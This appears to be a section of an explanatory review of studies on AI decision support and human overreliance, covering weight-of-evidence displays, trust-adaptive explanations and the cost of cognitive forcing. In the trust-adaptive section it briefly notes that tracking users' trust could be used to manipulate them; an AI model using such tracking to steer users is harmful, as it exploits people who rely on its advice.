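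Miller described two friends to an audience. One gives an opinion and defends it, while the other only comments on your ideas. Three of more than 100 people preferred the first. That is weak evidence about what people would choose at work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that users may prefer simple recommendations.

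Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. Their system calculated how strongly each feature of a house, such as its age, supported each price:

weight of evidence = log (share of houses at this price with the feature / share of other houses with the feature)

For example, if 60% of low-priced houses are old but only 20% of the others are, the ratio is 3 and the weight is positive, so being old counts in favour of a low price. A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, so the feature counts against a low price.

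One group saw the price the AI predicted and the evidence on it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence on all three prices, also without a prediction. The AI was right about half of the houses.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
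| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

Showing people evidence on all three prices reduced their agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 points, but it also reduced their agreement with correct ones by about 7 points. People took no more time, and their judgments were more accurate once their confidence was taken into account. Just hiding the prediction worked much less well, because people found it hard to interpret evidence without knowing which price it referred to.

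The AI was only 50% accurate, which favoured any design that made people follow it less. Even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction chose the right price instead, the gain from rejecting wrong predictions would equal the loss from rejecting right ones at an AI accuracy of about 76%. This is close to the break-even figure for cognitive forcing, and many current systems are more accurate than that on the tasks people use them for.

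Hiding the prediction also doesn't remove the AI's mistakes, since the evidence comes from the same model. The AI predicts the price with the most evidence in its favour, so a user who just adds up the evidence will reach the same answer. For one house, the evidence clearly favoured a medium price and all the participants chose it, but the correct price was high. To do better, they would have needed to use information the model didn't have or weigh the features differently.

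In a newer test, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

Benk and Miller argue that measuring only accuracy misses a difference in how people decide. They used how often people reported themes that were present and themes that were absent to calculate how much evidence people required before reporting one. Recommendations alone lowered this threshold by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. When the AI gave no recommendation, the threshold stayed close to that of people who had no AI. Expertise in the task didn't affect the threshold.

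A lower threshold means more false alarms and fewer misses. That would matter to a forensic analyst, for whom a false match could mean accusing an innocent person. But people without AI were very reluctant to report a theme, so a lower threshold isn't necessarily worse. The group that explored evidence also had a slightly lower threshold than people without AI (by 0.09), and the difference between its threshold and that of the group with bare recommendations could be due to chance. Recommendations with explanations had a clearer effect on the threshold.

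### Adjusting explanations to the user's trust

These designs treat all users alike, although some trust the AI too much and others too little. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested a system that shows users arguments for its advice when their trust is low and arguments against it when their trust is high.

Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. In each of 30 cases, they answered first, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. These ratings predicted what they did next. When doctors disagreed with the AI at first, they switched to its wrong diagnoses 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected its right diagnoses 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

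If the last rating was below 5, the system added a few sentences supporting its next answer. If it was above 8, the system added one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. GPT-4o had written both kinds of text in advance. These additions reduced inappropriate reliance (the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates) by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%.

These are the best results, and they apply only to cases where trust was low or high and the person had first disagreed with the AI. The improvement across all disagreements was smaller. Showing the same explanations in every case helped less, and always showing supporting ones made the doctors less accurate.

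Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the test with a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and now old. Sixty people answered science questions, half of them with adjusted explanations.

| Cases with low or high trust | Same display for all | Adjusted explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
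| Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The content of the explanations may be only part of the reason they helped, because people who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a 10-second pause without any explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. Explanations can also change trust, so the low-trust cases in the two groups may have involved different kinds of people or harder questions.

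A deployed system would need a measure of how much its user trusts it. Asking users to rate their trust after every case would soon become tiresome, and the researchers had little success inferring it from other data, such as the AI's recent record. Their estimates correlated only moderately with users' ratings (0.25 to 0.51) and were poor at identifying moments of low or high trust. Users would also need to learn promptly whether the advice had been right, and doctors often don't.

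The system would also need to determine whether the trust was justified. In these experiments, the AI was right 64% to 71% of the time, about as often as the participants, so high trust was usually a mistake. If an AI is right 98% of the time, complete trust is nearly justified, and frequent counterarguments could lead users to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason also want users to be told that the system is tracking their trust, because the same method could be used to manipulate them.

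### Putting the evidence next to the verdict

A system can also keep its recommendation and make the source material easy to check. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or do more research, and they could open each of two excerpts from the AI's source material with one click.

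All three groups saw the AI's verdict and a certainty figure. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third read no explanation.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
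| Based the decision partly on the evidence | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Based the decision partly on the explanation | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts. People consulted the evidence more than anything else, and only three of the 208 never opened any. In earlier studies that provided links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them, so putting the text on the same screen may make people much more likely to look at it.

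Written explanations seem to have replaced some checking of the evidence, since people who had them were less likely to open all of it. Skipping a source saves time if the explanation is accurate, but readers who skip it can't notice when the explanation quotes it out of context. Some participants caught mistakes in the AI's reasoning by reading both the explanation and the source.

In the later version of the study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people used the AI's verdict 50% of the time when they relied on the evidence and 64% when they didn't. This doesn't show that evidence prevents overreliance, because the comparison combines right and wrong verdicts, and people who already doubted a verdict may have been more likely to check it. Every group had access to the evidence, so a better test would withhold it from some participants.

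Evidence can also mislead users. The researchers left out the sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was credible.

### When the extra effort is worth it

A 30-second wait before each of 100 decisions adds 50 minutes. If the AI is wrong in 25 of them and the wait reduces overreliance by 16 percentage points, as cognitive forcing did on average in the meal experiment, users accept four fewer wrong suggestions, and avoiding each one takes about 12 minutes of waiting. If the AI is wrong in only five, users accept about one fewer, and avoiding each one takes about an hour. That could be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but not for a choice of side dish. This calculation also leaves out any good advice that users reject because of the wait.

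The cost-benefit account from the maze experiments suggests that users will resist such delays unless mistakes matter to them. Miller recommends evaluative AI only for fairly important decisions that people make infrequently, have time to consider and are accountable for. A radiologist's decisions on a long list of routine scans meet only some of these conditions.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, based partly on the AI's uncertainty. On Bansal's reviews, pausing only on the half of the answers with the lowest AI confidence would have halved the delay and still covered seven of the AI's eight mistakes. Users would have seen the eighth without a pause, and they might have checked it even less if they had learned that the system pauses when its confidence is low.
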